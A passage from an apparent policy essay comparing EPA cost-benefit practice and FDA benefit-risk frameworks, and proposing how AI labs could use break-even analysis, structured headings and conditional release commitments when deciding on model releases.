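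Resources for the Future, an environmental economics research group, disputes each of these reasons. The EPA had published ranges as well as single figures for decades, and had tested how its results changed under other assumptions. The national standards are policy decisions, not levels below which the air is harmless, and most experts the EPA consulted found no safe level. The group accepts that the estimates become less certain where the air is already clean, which is the EPA's best point, but that is a reason to publish a wider range. A rule that costs $30 million is worth having whether its benefits are $50 million or $400 million.

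The EPA also applied its doubts only to benefits, though costs are uncertain too. Companies often find cheaper ways to comply than predicted, and the argument over Peltzman's drug study shows how hard it is to value products that never appear. According to Resources for the Future, the EPA devoted six lines to uncertainty about costs and continued to publish the costs in dollars.

This is close to what Ackerman and Heinzerling warned about. The libertarian Cato Institute usually favours less regulation, but its *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* also criticises the change, saying it makes health less prominent in any evaluation because readers see small costs and savings for business with no figure for the health benefits lost. It is less clear that the missing figures caused the weaker rule. The administration wanted fewer regulations anyway, and may have dropped the figures because they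 were inconvenient.

The episode counts more strongly against Ackerman and Heinzerling's remedy, which is to stop pricing health. Prices had given clean air most of its weight in these analyses. When the EPA tightened its standard for fine particles in 2024, it could tell the public that the change would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032 and bring as much as $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent. Ackerman and Heinzerling could reply that an agency can count deaths without pricing them, and that they never proposed pricing only the industry's costs. That is fair, but if an agency stops pricing health, companies will probably still calculate their own costs in dollars.

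Sunstein's method, break-even analysis, is more useful because it can replace a missing estimate, but the person using it still needs some idea of the likely size of the effect. Health Policy Watch reports that the turbine rule will cost industry about $22.6 million a year. At $10 million for each death prevented, the rule would break even if it prevented just over two deaths a year, without counting any illness. Judging whether it would prevent that many requires converting tons of pollution into deaths, and the EPA no longer trusts its models for that step.

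Outsiders can supply the missing estimates for air pollution. In February 2026, the EPA repealed greenhouse gas standards for vehicles and estimated that this would save Americans money. In August, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that the repeal would cost Americans more than $700 billion over 25 years. Knowledge at Wharton's *The True Cost of Scrapping Vehicle Emissions Standards* (2026) covers an analysis that corrected the EPA's assumptions and accounting and found a net loss of $670 billion. A November article in the *Losing the Endangerment Finding* series estimated that the extra air pollution from repealing the vehicle and power-plant standards would add about $780 billion in losses to the climate benefits already lost.

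Fine particles in the air slightly raise the risk of common diseases for millions of people, but power station pollution isn't listed as a cause on death certificates. Researchers can estimate the total harm only because they have compared death rates in places with cleaner and dirtier air for decades. US government science agencies have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on this research since 1997. AI labs' records miss this kind of harm too. The labs also hold most of the usage records, so if a lab left a harm out of its analysis, an outside group couldn't produce its own estimate.

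### How the FDA weighs drugs in words

The FDA usually weighs a new drug's benefits and harms without converting them into money or a single score. A cancer drug, for example, may give patients four more months of life and cause nerve pain in a third of them. FDA staff fill in a table with fixed headings, and under each one they record the evidence, the uncertainties, and their conclusions and reasons. An AI lab could use much the same headings.

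| FDA heading | What the FDA asks about a drug | What a lab could ask about a model |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | How serious is the illness? | What problem does the model solve, and for whom? |
| Current options | How well do existing treatments work? | What can people already do with other models and tools? |
| Benefit | What did the trials show, and for which patients? | What do users achieve that they otherwise wouldn't? |
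| Risk and risk management | What harm could the drug do, and can doctors limit it? | Who could suffer harm, including non-users, and which safeguards work? |

The fixed headings make a gap in the evidence easy to see. If an AI company has no evidence about teenagers who use its companion chatbot, someone has to write that under "uncertainties", and the person who signs the decision will read it. In an essay with no set form, the company can leave the subject out. Anthropic, for instance, left sycophancy and job losses out of its cost-benefit test, deferring them to other documents.

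Describing effects in words also leaves a lot of room for judgement. In 2020, none of the FDA's outside advisers accepted the main trial of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, as adequate evidence that it worked. The FDA approved the drug the next year because it reduced a protein in the brain that may be linked to the disease. A table with the right headings let critics see exactly which step they disagreed with, but it didn't settle how much the protein reduction was worth as evidence.

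Aducanumab's approval was conditional. Since 1992, the FDA has been able to approve a drug for a serious illness based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, if the company then runs a trial to confirm that patients do better. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the drug. After Vioxx, Congress also gave the agency power to require studies of suspected safety problems once a drug is on sale.

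Conditional approval suits decisions in which people would die waiting for full evidence, but it depends on someone enforcing the condition. The FDA conditionally approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. In 2019 the follow-up trial found no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023 while its maker contested the withdrawal. Companies had little reason to hurry a trial that could only reduce their sales. A 2022 law lets the FDA require that the follow-up trial be under way before it approves a drug.

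A lab could make the same kind of promise. For example, it could release a companion chatbot to adults and commit to a one-year study of loneliness with a holdout group. It would start the study before launch and say in advance what result would lead it to withdraw or change the model. The promise would be worth little for a model with open weights, and worth more if someone outside the lab could enforce it.

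### Which of these tools labs use

Labs use parts of these methods, mostly for catastrophic risks, but no large lab appears to have published a break-even analysis for a release.

| Tool | What labs do now | What they would need to add |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | OpenAI compares some risks with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic with the models of 2023 | The same baseline for benefits and harms |
| Alternatives | Labs choose between gated, staged and general access | A published comparison of the options they rejected |
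| Weighing in words | Anthropic publishes a risk-benefit determination | Fixed headings, with the uncertainties under each |
| List of unmeasured effects | Anthropic names the speeding-up of AI development as a caveat | Diffuse harms, and harm to people who don't use the model |
| Break-even analysis | Nothing published | An estimate of what a delay would cost |
| Release on condition of later studies | OpenAI states conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold | A named study, a deadline and a consequence |
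| Money value for diffuse harm | Nothing published | Evidence that nobody yet holds |

Labs could use every tool except the last now, because each needs only information that a lab already has or a promise that it could make. Break-even analysis would probably be the easiest to start with. For example, based on the figures in Anthropic's Risk Reports, an attack with a new biological weapon would cause at least $138 trillion in damage. A delay that costs $300 million would therefore be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of such an attack by more than about 1 in 460,000. Anthropic's lowest estimate of that chance, with ten potential attackers, is roughly 1 in 20,000 per decade, so the delay would have to eliminate only about 4% of the risk.

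With a harm that large, almost any delay passes the test if it helps at all. That doesn't mean Anthropic should delay every model, because a delay might not help. It prevents nothing if the attackers would use another company's model, or if the extra months of testing wouldn't lead to a better safeguard. The lab therefore has to ask what it would do with the time, which its staff can judge better than the size of the catastrophe.

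To put a money value on diffuse harm, researchers would need something like the link between air pollution and death rates. For chatbots, they would have to know how much each extra hour of use changes the risk of, say, depression or a bad financial decision, for different kinds of people and different models. No large-scale study has yet linked the labs' usage records to what happened to users afterwards. Even with such a study, the findings would be harder to apply than those on air pollution, because soot today is much like soot in 1990, whereas a study of a chatbot's long-term effects will describe a model that its maker replaced years earlier.
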